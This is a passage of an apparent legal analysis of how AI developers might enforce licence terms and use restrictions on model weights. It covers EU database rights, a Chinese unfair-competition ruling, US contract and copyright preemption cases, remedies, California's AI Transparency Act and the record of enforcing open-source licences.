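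The European Union has a separate right for databases, which requires neither a human author nor creativity. Under a 1996 directive, a person or company based in the EU that invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of them. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start another term. A Wolters Kluwer post argues that this right could cover model weights, because a weights file is a large collection of numbers that computers can look up individually, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map. If this is correct, the owner could also control fine-tuned versions that keep a substantial part of the original weights, and could enforce licence terms against people who never accepted them.

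To qualify as a database, model weights must be independent items that keep their value when separated, but a single weight conveys no information without the rest. The post responds that the test in the map case is value to anyone interested in the material, not just to a typical user. Even so, people who want weights almost always want them together.

The investment rule is a larger problem. In *BHB v William Hill*, a case about horse-racing data, the Court of Justice held that money spent on finding and collecting existing material counts, but money spent on creating the material does not. Training seems to create the weights. The post suggests that training only collects and organises numbers that already exist, in the abstract and in the training data. But every figure in every database exists as an abstract number, so this argument would make the court's distinction meaningless. The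 post also suggests that training structures the existing data and so counts as investment in presentation. This is a better argument, though no court appears to have accepted it for weights.

Success would also help only some developers. Mistral AI, which is based in Paris, might qualify for the right, but Meta, an American company, and Alibaba, a Chinese one, would not. The United States has no equivalent right.

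### The Beijing decision on a Douyin video effect

A Chinese court has protected weights without deciding that anyone owns them. On June 15, 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into manga characters in real time. Douyin had trained the model behind it on characters drawn by artists, paired with data from real people. On August 4, Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its app B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and parameters. These dates and claims appear in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

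A district court found unfair competition, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld its judgment on March 31, 2025. The appeal judges considered whether Yiruike could have accessed the model, how closely the two models matched, and whether Yiruike had evidence of developing its own. China IP Law Update reports that they found the models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. Such a match is strong evidence of copying, because two teams that train separately would not normally arrive at the same numbers. Yiruike could not explain the match, so the court inferred that it had used Douyin's model directly.

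The court then applied Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule against dishonest business conduct. Douyin had spent heavily on its model and gained users and income from it, which gave it a "competitive interest" that the law protects. Yiruike had used Douyin's model to compete for the same users without paying to draw training data and train a model itself. The judges considered this contrary to accepted business ethics in the AI field. China's Supreme People's Court included the decision in a list of typical cases in September 2025. The list is meant to make lower courts more consistent, although Chinese courts do not follow precedent the way American courts do.

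The court did not extend copyright protection to Douyin's model, and OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) also reports that the court found no copyright infringement. The Supreme People's Court's account of the case gives only the reasoning on unfair competition, so it is hard to tell whether the judges objected to copyright in weights generally or only to Douyin's claim.

Douyin won without having a contract with Yiruike, as a developer would need to do if its weights reached a stranger. But it won because Yiruike was a competitor that had copied Douyin's model instead of developing its own. A cloud company that sold access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 without the required agreement might be in a similar position to Yiruike, but a police force that used a model for forbidden surveillance would not be competing with the developer. Douyin had also never offered its model for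 download, whereas an open-weight developer invites the public to copy. That developer would have to argue that the copying was unfair only because the copier broke the licence. In the United States, a developer bringing such a claim would usually have to rely on state law, which federal copyright law may preempt.

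## Whom the contract binds and what a court can award

A developer that does not own its weights can still sue a user for breach of contract. It has to show that the user agreed to the terms and that federal copyright law does not override them, then persuade a court to award a worthwhile remedy. Open-weight developers have trouble at each step. Robot sellers are in a stronger position, mainly because people write firmware, so copyright protects it.

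### Agreeing to the terms

Agreement is easiest to prove when the contract is signed. A police force that signs the sale terms for a Spot robot cannot plausibly deny having agreed to them. People who download open-weight models usually sign nothing, so a court has to decide from what they saw and did whether they agreed to the terms.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on CD-ROM, including a cheap consumer version under a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. The licence was inside the box, so he could not read it before paying, but the program displayed it and would not continue until he accepted. The federal appeals court in Chicago held him to the licence because he could have returned the product after reading it.

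In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), by contrast, the federal appeals court in New York held that users had not accepted licence terms by clicking a button to download a free program, because a reasonable person would have missed the terms. Netscape's web page mentioned the licence only below the button, where visitors would not see it unless they scrolled down.

Courts now sort online terms roughly by how users are asked to agree to them. Henderson and Lemley describe a 2025 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, under which terms that users must click to accept are enforceable, terms posted somewhere on a site are not, and a notice beside a sign-in button falls in between. Users do not have to read the terms to be bound, and hardly any do. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to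 all 86 AI tools they examined, and cite an earlier study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

Meta and Stability AI therefore have a good case against anyone who downloads from their official pages, where users must click to accept. But Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. A licence file that merely sits in the folder with the weights is closer to Netscape's notice. A company that knows about the terms has a weaker defence than a casual visitor. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the New York court held a company to posted terms because it came back for data every day knowing the terms. That reasoning fits model downloads less well, because someone who has downloaded a model has no need to come back.

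### When copyright law overrides the contract

The US Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract claims arise under state law. Henderson and Lemley explain that preemption generally extends even to unprotected material of a kind that copyright deals with, such as facts in a book. A developer therefore cannot avoid preemption just by conceding that copyright does not protect its weights. The concession may even weaken the developer's case, because the contract then looks like a private substitute for a right that Congress withheld.

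The Chicago court rejected this argument in *ProCD*. It reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. On that view, copyright law almost never preempts a contract. *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google*, on Eric Goldman's blog, counts more than 300 federal opinions on the question and calls *ProCD*'s approach the majority one.

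The New York court takes a narrower view of what a contract adds to copyright. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms forbade commercial copying. It accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the court held that a claim based on a promise not to copy is effectively a copyright claim, and dismissed it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2023 (SCOTUSblog, *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC*), so the outcome still depends partly on where the developer sues.

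In May 2024, William Alsup, a judge in San Francisco, reached the same result as in Genius's case by different reasoning. X, the social network, had sued Bright Data for collecting public posts and selling them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data*, X argued that Bright Data had accepted X's terms by clicking when it opened an account. Alsup still dismissed the claim because enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, a ground known as conflict preemption. X did not own its users' posts, yet its terms would have let it stop others from copying them, even where copyright law allows copying as fair use.

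Alsup's test avoids *ProCD*, because the court in that case never considered it. The law professor Guy Rub welcomed this approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, because Ninth Circuit precedents had blocked the older argument. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and an appeal became unlikely when the parties reported a settlement in principle in June 2025 (MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping*).

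In X's case against Bright Data, Judge Alsup contrasted X's standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A licence that Moonshot AI negotiates with a cloud company should therefore be safer than a click-through licence with the same wording. MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules* reports that Alsup later allowed X to claim that automated visits had impaired its servers, but again rejected its claims about copied data. A company that hosts a model could make a similar claim about impaired servers, but an open-weight developer could not, since its users run the model on their own computers.

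### Weapons bans and bans on training rivals

Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat restrictions differently according to what they forbid.

| Restriction | Under *ProCD* | Under *Genius* | Under Alsup's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of rival models | Probably survives preemption | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| No commercial use | Almost certainly survives | Fails if it only forbids copying unprotected material | Doubtful |
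| No harmful use | Probably survives | May survive | Uncertain, though public policy favours the developer |

Most companies that host models forbid users to train competing models on the outputs, a practice often called distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this, and a US trade commissioner called it unfair competition. Henderson and Lemley consider the ban nearly identical to Genius's. The developer does not own the outputs, and many developers expressly leave any rights in them to the user, yet the contract would control how people copy and reuse the outputs. AI companies also defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, which makes it awkward for them to deny rivals the same defence.

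A ban on competing can also make the developer's copyright unenforceable. Courts refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner uses to suppress competition beyond the copyright itself, as one did in 1990 over a software licence that barred customers from making rival products for 99 years. That rule may not apply if the developer has no copyright, but antitrust law can. Judge Alsup, for example, let Bright Data pursue antitrust counterclaims over X's terms (Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper*, 2025). Users can generally post outputs online, and even an enforceable ban does not bind a rival that collects them there, because the rival never agreed to it.

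Responsible-use terms are more likely to survive preemption because they are not mainly about copying. A contract claim normally escapes preemption if it requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the organisers of a disinformation campaign who had copied text from ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception and would not have complained about the copying alone. The policy argument is also stronger, since few judges want to protect election fraud, and Alsup himself said that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws.

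The wording of a term can undo this advantage. The image service Midjourney once threatened to collect money from users who infringed other people's copyrights and cost the company money. This looks like a responsible-use term, but Henderson and Lemley think a suit over it could fail because it would be about copying. A more general objection is that several courts have held that a defendant's knowledge or intent is not enough to make a claim different in kind from a copyright claim, and many safety terms differ from a plain ban on copying only in the user's intent. The objection is weaker against a rule about running a model, such as a ban on using it to aim weapons, than against a rule about publishing what it writes. Henderson and Lemley accept that responsible-use terms could also fail if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning.

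AI companies have their own reason not to test these questions in court. Many of them collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it. A company that persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly would give those websites a precedent to use against it.

### One download, one re-upload

Suppose A clicks to accept a licence and downloads a model. The licence forbids surveillance and requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence. A uploads the model to another site under the MIT licence, which allows any use. B, a company that sells surveillance software, downloads A's copy, never sees the original terms, and builds a product that those terms forbid.

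The developer has a sound claim against A, who agreed to the licence and broke it by uploading the model without it. The developer can end A's permission to use the model and ask A to delete it. Damages would be harder to win, because the developer gave the model away and would struggle to show how much it lost from the upload. If A is a student, A may also be unable to pay.

Under the rule lawyers call privity, the developer has no ordinary contract claim against B, because B agreed only to the MIT licence. The developer could accuse B of interfering with its contract with A, but that claim normally requires B to have known of the contract and induced the breach, and A broke the licence before B arrived. The answer changes if B asked A to strip out the terms, because the two then acted together. A warning letter to B now would not create a contract, since B already has the file and needs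 nothing more from the developer.

If the developer had a copyright in the weights, it could enforce that copyright against B as well. The MIT licence would not protect B, because A could not grant rights that A did not have, and an innocent mistake is no defence to infringement.

A flow-down clause like the one in Google's older Gemma terms would require A to write the restrictions into an enforceable agreement with B. If A does so, B's promise is to A, so the developer still needs a legal basis for enforcing it, such as wording in the agreement that gives the developer that right. If A ignores the clause, as in this example, A's breach is clearer, but the developer still has no contract claim against B.

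Flow-down clauses thus depend on each person in the chain passing the restrictions on. If nine in ten do, the restrictions survive five transfers about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). That figure is too high for a public model, because a deliberate violator can look for an unrestricted copy, and it takes only one careless uploader to supply it. The clauses are more useful when a developer supplies a few known resellers, because it can check whether they comply and stop supplying those that don't.

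US hacking law does not make up for the limits of contract law. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing a system they may lawfully access. Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to say that someone who removes safeguards from downloaded weights is hacking. The Ninth Circuit also read the Act narrowly in August 2026, when it held that if an AI tool visits a website on a user's behalf, the user "accesses" the site, not the tool (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

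### Machines that change hands

Patents bind people who have signed no contract, but under *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a robot maker that has sold a robot cannot use its patents to restrict how a second-hand buyer uses it. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought empty cartridges from those customers, refilled them and sold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. The Supreme Court applied the rule of exhaustion, holding that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, whatever the customer had promised. Lexmark could still sue its customers for breaking their promises, but Impression Products had made none.

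Copyright has a similar rule, so software sellers usually say that they license each copy instead of selling it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), an architecture firm had upgraded its design software and sold its old discs, which it had agreed to destroy, to Timothy Vernor, who offered them on eBay. The Ninth Circuit held that the firm had never owned the copies. Under its test, a customer is a licensee and not an owner if the copyright owner says that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfers, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Vernor therefore did not own the copies either, and exhaustion did not protect his sales.

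The same reasoning could give robot makers a claim that open-weight developers lack. The buyer of a Boston Dynamics Spot robot owns the hardware but has only a licence for the software, and that licence ends if the buyer uses the robot as a weapon. Starting the robot loads its software into memory, which US courts generally treat as making a copy. An owner without a valid licence may therefore infringe copyright by switching the robot on. This could also apply to a second-hand buyer who never saw Boston Dynamics' terms, if the licence did not transfer with the robot.

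Whether courts would go that far is uncertain. Vernor's discs were separate from any machine, but a robot is useless without its firmware, so a judge may hesitate to say that people can own robots but not run them. The New York court pays less attention to the label "licence" and more to what the customer can do with the copy, such as keep it forever or destroy it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012) that a permanent software licence granted for a single fee counts as a sale, so the customer may resell the copy.

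Lawyers call a restriction that binds later owners a servitude. Servitudes on land, such as a rule against opening a shop on a residential street, are common, and buyers can find them in public land records. Courts have long been more hostile to servitudes on goods. Glen Robinson argued in 2004 that this hostility had little justification. Molly Shaffer Van Houweling in effect replied in *The New Servitudes* (2008), which compared software licences with the land rules. It found the traditional worries still relevant: later owners may not know about a restriction, circumstances change after it is written, and it can harm people outside the deal. In 2016, Christina Mulligan extended the discussion to internet-connected goods, such as cars and appliances, where a software licence can restrict the use of the whole object.

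Robinson's side has a fair point about price, since Lexmark's customers got a discount for accepting the restriction. Notice also seems to be less of a problem for a robot than for a toner cartridge, because a robot can display its restrictions every time it starts. Changing circumstances are still a concern. A ban on mounting weapons will probably make sense in ten years, but a ban on unapproved batteries may stop making sense if the company that makes the approved ones closes. Courts could reasonably enforce a narrow safety rule against later owners while rejecting one that protects sales, though existing doctrine does not make that distinction.

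### Damages, injunctions and agreed penalties

A court normally sets damages for breach of contract to put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the other side had performed. This works well for commercial terms. If a cloud company ignores Moonshot AI's revenue threshold, Moonshot can point to the fee it charges other companies as its loss. This approach does not work for most safety terms. When someone uses a free model to harass a stranger, the harm falls on the stranger, who has no contract with either the user or the developer. The developer has lost no fee, and can rarely prove that one user's conduct damaged its reputation by a particular amount.

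In some places, a developer that cannot show damage has no claim for breach. Alsup noted in X's case that this is the rule in California (MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*). The developer could try to claim the violator's profits instead, but courts seldom award those for breach of contract. A separate claim for unjust enrichment may also be preempted. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected website owners' unjust enrichment claim against Google on that ground. Developers therefore have some of their weakest prospects of recovering money under the terms most likely to survive preemption.

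A developer might do better to ask for an injunction, an order to stop. Courts grant one when money would not repair the harm, after weighing the hardship to each side and the public interest. It helps the developer that the harm is hard to price, and the public interest favours a ban on weapons or sexual images of real people. But the developer still has to show harm to itself, and a licence clause declaring that any breach causes "irreparable harm" will not settle the matter. Courts even more rarely order a party to carry out a promise, such as publishing source code, according to *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024).

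An injunction is also less useful when violations are hard to detect. If a court ordered A to take down the upload, anyone could check that the page was gone. If it ordered a company to stop running a model on private servers, the company would risk punishment for contempt, but the developer might never learn of a violation.

Parties can try to avoid having to prove loss by agreeing on a sum in advance. X's 2024 terms, for example, set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day beyond the permitted amount. American courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the claimant's own loss, but strike them down as penalties if the sum is meant to deter breach. X can at least relate its figure to the cost of servers and the price of data. A developer that set damages of $1 million for each use of its free model in a weapon would be setting a deterrent,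 which the rule forbids, so developers cannot strengthen a weak deterrent by writing a larger sum into the licence.

English law is more willing to enforce fixed charges for breach of contract. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed two free hours in a car park, although the operator had lost nothing directly. The judges asked whether the operator had a legitimate interest in making people leave on time and whether the charge was out of proportion to that interest. A free model with a charge for forbidden uses somewhat resembles a free car park with a charge for overstaying, so a moderate charge might be enforceable in England, though no court seems to have considered one.

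### Defendants abroad or unknown

A developer must also find the violator and bring them before a court. In the United States, it can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the judge to make a hosting site reveal an account's details, but those details may be false. If the defendant lives abroad, a clause choosing the developer's home courts helps. Newman and Sawicki found that a substantial majority of AI tools had terms requiring disputes to be resolved in the provider's home jurisdiction. Such a clause binds A, who accepted it, but not B.

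A developer that wins in its home courts may still collect little if the defendant's assets are abroad. The United States and China, for example, have no treaty requiring each to enforce the other's court judgments. Both have joined the New York Convention, under which more than 170 countries agree to enforce arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A developer that expects foreign customers may therefore do better with an arbitration clause. Only 51% of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied had one, and many of those excluded intellectual-property disputes. Arbitration requires consent, so it can help against a foreign reseller that signed a contract but not against an anonymous uploader's customers.

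### California's rules on AI licences

California briefly required AI developers to restrict licensees by contract and to revoke the licences of those who broke the restriction. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, makes developers embed hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. The original wording, reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, required developers to bind licensees by contract to keep the labelling function, and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled it. These rules came into force on August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

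The compulsory contract term and the automatic duty to revoke lasted less than two months. An amendment, SB 1000, removed both when it took effect on September 30, 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters, a developer must tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the licence. If it then learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it must either terminate the licensee's permission or send a notice within 72 hours. A licensee that receives a notice must restore compliance or stop using and distributing the system, including modified copies, and must report back within 96 hours. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the licensee has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

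The amended Act also applies to more developers because it drops the threshold of one million monthly users, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). But it does not require them to monitor their licensees, so an open-weight developer that does not learn of a violation has no duty to act under the Act.

State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and for developers each day counts as a separate violation. This avoids most of the difficulties with private terms, because the licensee's duty comes from a statute and doesn't depend on clicking to accept terms, and nobody has to prove a loss. Henderson and Lemley had recommended this general approach, in which legislators rather than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

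The Act does less about re-uploads. If A stripped the labelling function from an image model and posted the altered model anonymously, the developer would have no identifiable licensee to notify. It is also unclear whether B, whose licence came from A, would count as the developer's licensee. The hosting site may be easier to reach. Morgan Lewis explains that from January 1, 2027, sites offering generative AI systems may not knowingly provide ones without the required labelling.

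## How open-source licences have been enforced and ignored

Programmers have enforced licences on freely published code for more than twenty years. Most of their cases concern copyleft, a licence condition that requires anyone who distributes modified software to share its source code on the same terms. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux operating system used in many routers and televisions.

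### Conditions and promises

Copyleft is enforceable mainly because a breach can become copyright infringement. A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If the permission depends on a condition, anyone who copies the software without meeting the condition has no permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. If the user has instead made a promise alongside the permission, breaking it leaves the permission in place, and the owner has only a contract claim, which raises difficulties over whether the user agreed to the terms and what damages are due.

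*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American case on open-source conditions. Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that made software for controlling model trains. The software's licence let people copy and change the files "provided that" they kept certain notices and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices. A trial judge thought Jacobsen had at most a contract claim. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the terms were conditions, partly because "provided that" usually introduces a condition under California law. It also accepted that programmers who charge nothing can still have an economic interest in their terms, for example because credit brings them users and contributors. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

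In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit limited which licence breaches count as copyright infringement. Blizzard runs the online game World of Warcraft, and its terms forbade bots, which are programs that play on a person's behalf. MDY sold a bot called Glider. Blizzard argued that players who used it infringed copyright, because the game copies itself into memory whenever it runs and Blizzard had not permitted bot users to make that copy. The court rejected this argument, holding that a breach counts as infringement only if it involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Players who use a bot do no more copying, adapting or distributing than other players. The judges worried that software companies could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it. Blizzard did win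 part of the case, because Glider got past a technical lock.

Careful drafting therefore cannot turn every use restriction into a copyright condition. Meta's requirement to pass on a copy of the Llama licence concerns distribution, like the notices in Jacobsen's licence. Its ban on weapons work concerns what people do with a model they already have, like Blizzard's ban on bots, and adding the words "provided that" would not change this. Payment is an exception, because the Ninth Circuit suggested in a footnote that someone who keeps using a work without paying for it may infringe, even though paying has no direct link to copying. This exception would help Moonshot AI more than a developer whose terms forbid surveillance.

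### What happened in court

The main cases over open-source terms vary widely in what the winners received.

| Case | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|
| *Welte v. Sitecom*, Munich, 2004 | Injunction | No damages |
| *Welte v. D-Link*, Frankfurt, 2006 | Judgment for Welte | His costs |
| BusyBox developers v. Monsoon Multimedia, New York, 2007 | Settlement | Undisclosed |
| *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, California, 2006–2010 | Settlement | $100,000 |
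| Software Freedom Conservancy v. Westinghouse, New York, 2010 | Default judgment and injunction | $90,000, plus about $48,000 in legal costs |
| *Artifex v. Hancom*, California, 2017 | Settlement | Undisclosed |
| *Hellwig v. VMware*, Hamburg, 2016–2019 | Dismissed | None |
| *Entr'ouvert v. Orange*, Paris, 2024 | Judgment for Entr'ouvert | €500,000 for lost income and €150,000 for moral harm |

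Harald Welte, a German programmer who had written part of the Linux firewall, first sent warning letters to companies that sold his code in routers without offering the source. He asked each one to sign a declaration that it would stop, and sued Sitecom when it refused. A Munich court held that a distributor loses its rights under the GPL by breaking the terms, so Sitecom's further sales infringed Welte's copyright. D-Link stopped but refused to pay Welte's costs, arguing that the GPL was invalid. A Frankfurt court pointed out that without a valid licence D-Link would have had no permission to distribute the code at all. This reasoning makes the GPL hard for defendants to attack in court.

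In the United States, most early suits concerned BusyBox, a bundle of small utilities used in many Linux devices. Two of its developers brought the first American GPL suit in September 2007, against Monsoon Multimedia, which settled within weeks. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, then sued 14 electronics sellers in December 2009. According to Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again*, 13 had settled or were in productive settlement talks when a court gave judgment against the last, Westinghouse, which had failed to comply.

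The Westinghouse award shows a second advantage of an infringement claim. For works registered in time, US copyright law lets a court award a sum within a fixed range without proof of loss, and raise it if the infringement was wilful. BusyBox's developers gave their software away, so they would have struggled to prove that Westinghouse had cost them $90,000.

Artifex and Entr'ouvert could prove a loss more easily because both also sold commercial licences to companies that did not want to publish their source code. Hancom, a South Korean maker of office software, had built Artifex's Ghostscript into its word processor without buying a licence or publishing its source code. In 2017 a California judge let Artifex pursue a contract claim as well as a copyright claim, and accepted that the price of a commercial licence could be used to measure damages. Orange had used Entr'ouvert's login software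 in a French government website. Two lower courts treated the dispute as only a contract matter, but France's highest civil court overruled them in 2022. Entr'ouvert had by then been in court for 11 years, and few volunteers could afford to litigate for that long.

Copyright holders could still lose in court. Christoph Hellwig, a contributor to Linux, accused VMware of combining Linux code with its own product in breach of the GPL. The Hamburg courts dismissed his claim because he had not shown precisely which of his own contributions VMware was using. Tracing one person's contributions can take a great deal of work in a project with thousands of authors.

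Most disputes never produced a judgment. Welte reported in 2006 that his project had concluded about 100 cases, in or out of court, and claimed success in all of them. This figure and the 13 out of 14 come from the side enforcing the licence, and nobody seems to have made a neutral count. Both figures are still believable, because a company that has already used free code can usually comply cheaply by publishing the source. The Conservancy has also made compliance its main aim and treats lawsuits as a last resort.

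### Can a buyer enforce the licence?

Copyright holders brought all the earlier US suits over version 2 of the GPL, according to DLA Piper (2026). Software Freedom Conservancy's case against the television maker Vizio could extend the right to sue to customers. The Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL software in it and asked for the source code. It considered Vizio's answers inadequate and sued in California on October 19, 2021. It seeks no money, but wants an order making Vizio hand over the code. It argues that buyers are third-party beneficiaries of the GPL, meaning people who did not make the contract but whom the parties intended to benefit, and who may therefore enforce it.

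Vizio replied that the GPL is only a copyright licence, so the dispute belonged in federal court. A federal judge rejected this argument on May 13, 2022 and sent the case back to state court (LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts*). On December 29, 2023, the state court also held that copyright law does not preempt the contract claim (DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024)). A duty to publish source code is easier to defend against preemption than a ban on copying, because copyright law alone never requires anyone to publish anything.

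Vizio won a narrower point on December 23, 2025. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that the judge read version 2 of the GPL as requiring companies to share code. On that reading, companies don't have to let owners reinstall a modified version on the device or ensure that the device still works afterwards. Software Freedom Conservancy played down the ruling and still maintains that users are entitled to the installation scripts. Version 3 does require companies to supply the information needed to install modified code, but it did not apply to the television in this case.

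In the latest known ruling, from February 17, 2026, the judge found it unsettled whether buyers may enforce the GPL, and left the question for trial because the answer depends partly on disputed evidence about what the licence was meant to do. A jury would also have to consider the argument that Vizio made a separate promise by offering the source code through a menu on the television, an offer that a Conservancy employee says they accepted. The court had already dropped a trial date of January 12 (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*), and PPC Land gave the new date as August 10. Baker Botts notes that the Conservancy must also prove that the breach harmed it, which may be hard for a charity that lost no money.

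### What developers do when nobody sues

Lawsuits reveal little about how often people follow licences in ordinary work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tried to measure this for AI. They gathered the listed details, including any declared licences, of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish source code, for Python programs that mention any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the structure of each program to confirm that it loads the model and does not just name it in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the project, using a table of which licences are compatible.

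The study found a conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project, or 35.5%. In almost 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive one. Without those cases, the rate would be about 5%. The European Commission's compatibility table, which has no rules for such AI licences, gave a rate of 3.2% on the same links. The 35.5% figure therefore depends heavily on whether putting a permissive label on the project breaks the model's licence.

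A permissive licence on a project that uses a model often may not mean that the model's own terms were removed. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on a chatbot's code is licensing that code, and the program may fetch the model from Hugging Face, where each user can see the model's terms. The programmer then distributes no copy of the model and may have no duty to pass its licence on. Jewitt and colleagues also found permissive licences on 81.5% of projects that call proprietary models over the internet, but this does not show that those projects removed terms of service such as OpenAI's. Project licences are also an unreliable sign of removed terms in their finding that 25.3% of links from copyleft models led to copyleft projects, while only 0.4% of links from models with AI licences led to projects with AI licences. Strong copyleft requires the whole derived program to use the same terms,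 but an AI licence often requires only that a copy of its terms accompany the model.

The study is better evidence that restrictions tend to become hard to notice once a model is built into a project. Someone who reads only the project's licence will not learn that the model inside must not be used for military work, for example. But the study cannot show whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and it leaves out private code, including most commercial products.

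*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and selected those in which all three were labelled with an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence. These permissive licences require people who redistribute the work to keep its notices. The researchers scanned each item's files for at least 90% of the licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the 4,077 models had both, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 leading organisations, 7 had both.

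The difference between models and applications is probably due in large part to the websites that host them. GitHub projects conventionally include a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users usually declare a licence on the model's description page. Wu and colleagues, cited in the 2026 audit, found incomplete licences in only about 7% to 15% of packages in three large software libraries, so programmers can do much better where convention and tools encourage it.

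A company that publishes its own model without a copyright notice cannot infringe its own copyright, so the figure of 7 in 462 does not show that leading companies broke other people's licences in the remaining cases. The omission makes compliance harder for everyone else, though, because they cannot preserve a notice that never existed. Where a model did have complete documents, the application kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links, though some of those applications may not have distributed a copy of the model.

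The scanner could miss licences in unusual places, but a check against full scans suggested that it missed too few to explain the result. Coverage is a larger limitation, because the audit could trace complete chains only through models that name their training datasets or build on a model that does, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name theirs. The audit also excluded every licence with a use restriction, so it measures how carefully people handle licence documents and offers no direct evidence about misuse. Still, the habit of leaving out licence texts will make it harder to prove that a user agreed to a weapons ban.

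### Good, evil and human rights

Programmers tried moral restrictions long before AI developers did. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, released software under the MIT licence with an extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Many programmers used the code, but organisations that check licences carefully were warier. Crockford has said that IBM asked him for an exemption because it could not promise that its customers would do no evil, and that he gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use the software for evil. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, classed the licence as non-free. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred code under the licence from its projects, so some projects had to switch to other libraries.

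The maintainers of Crockford's main Java library dropped the sentence in 2022 and put the code in the public domain. Nobody is known to have gone to court over it in the twenty years before that. Its only visible effect was to make cautious organisations find other software or ask for permission, and it does not seem to have deterred anyone who intended harm.

The Hippocratic License is more precise, forbidding the use of software to violate human rights and referring to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Coraline Ada Ehmke published it in 2019, when programmers were protesting against software companies' contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency. A later version lets developers add clauses on particular subjects. The Open Source Initiative does not accept it as an open-source licence, so many companies and the main Linux distributions exclude software released under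 it. Few large projects adopted it, and there are no known court cases about it either.

RAIL licences spread much further, probably more because of how people build models than because of greater enthusiasm for moral clauses. A programmer who dislikes the terms of a small library can usually replace it in an afternoon, but someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion needs that model or one like it, and its licence requires them to pass the restrictions on.

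### What carries over to use restrictions

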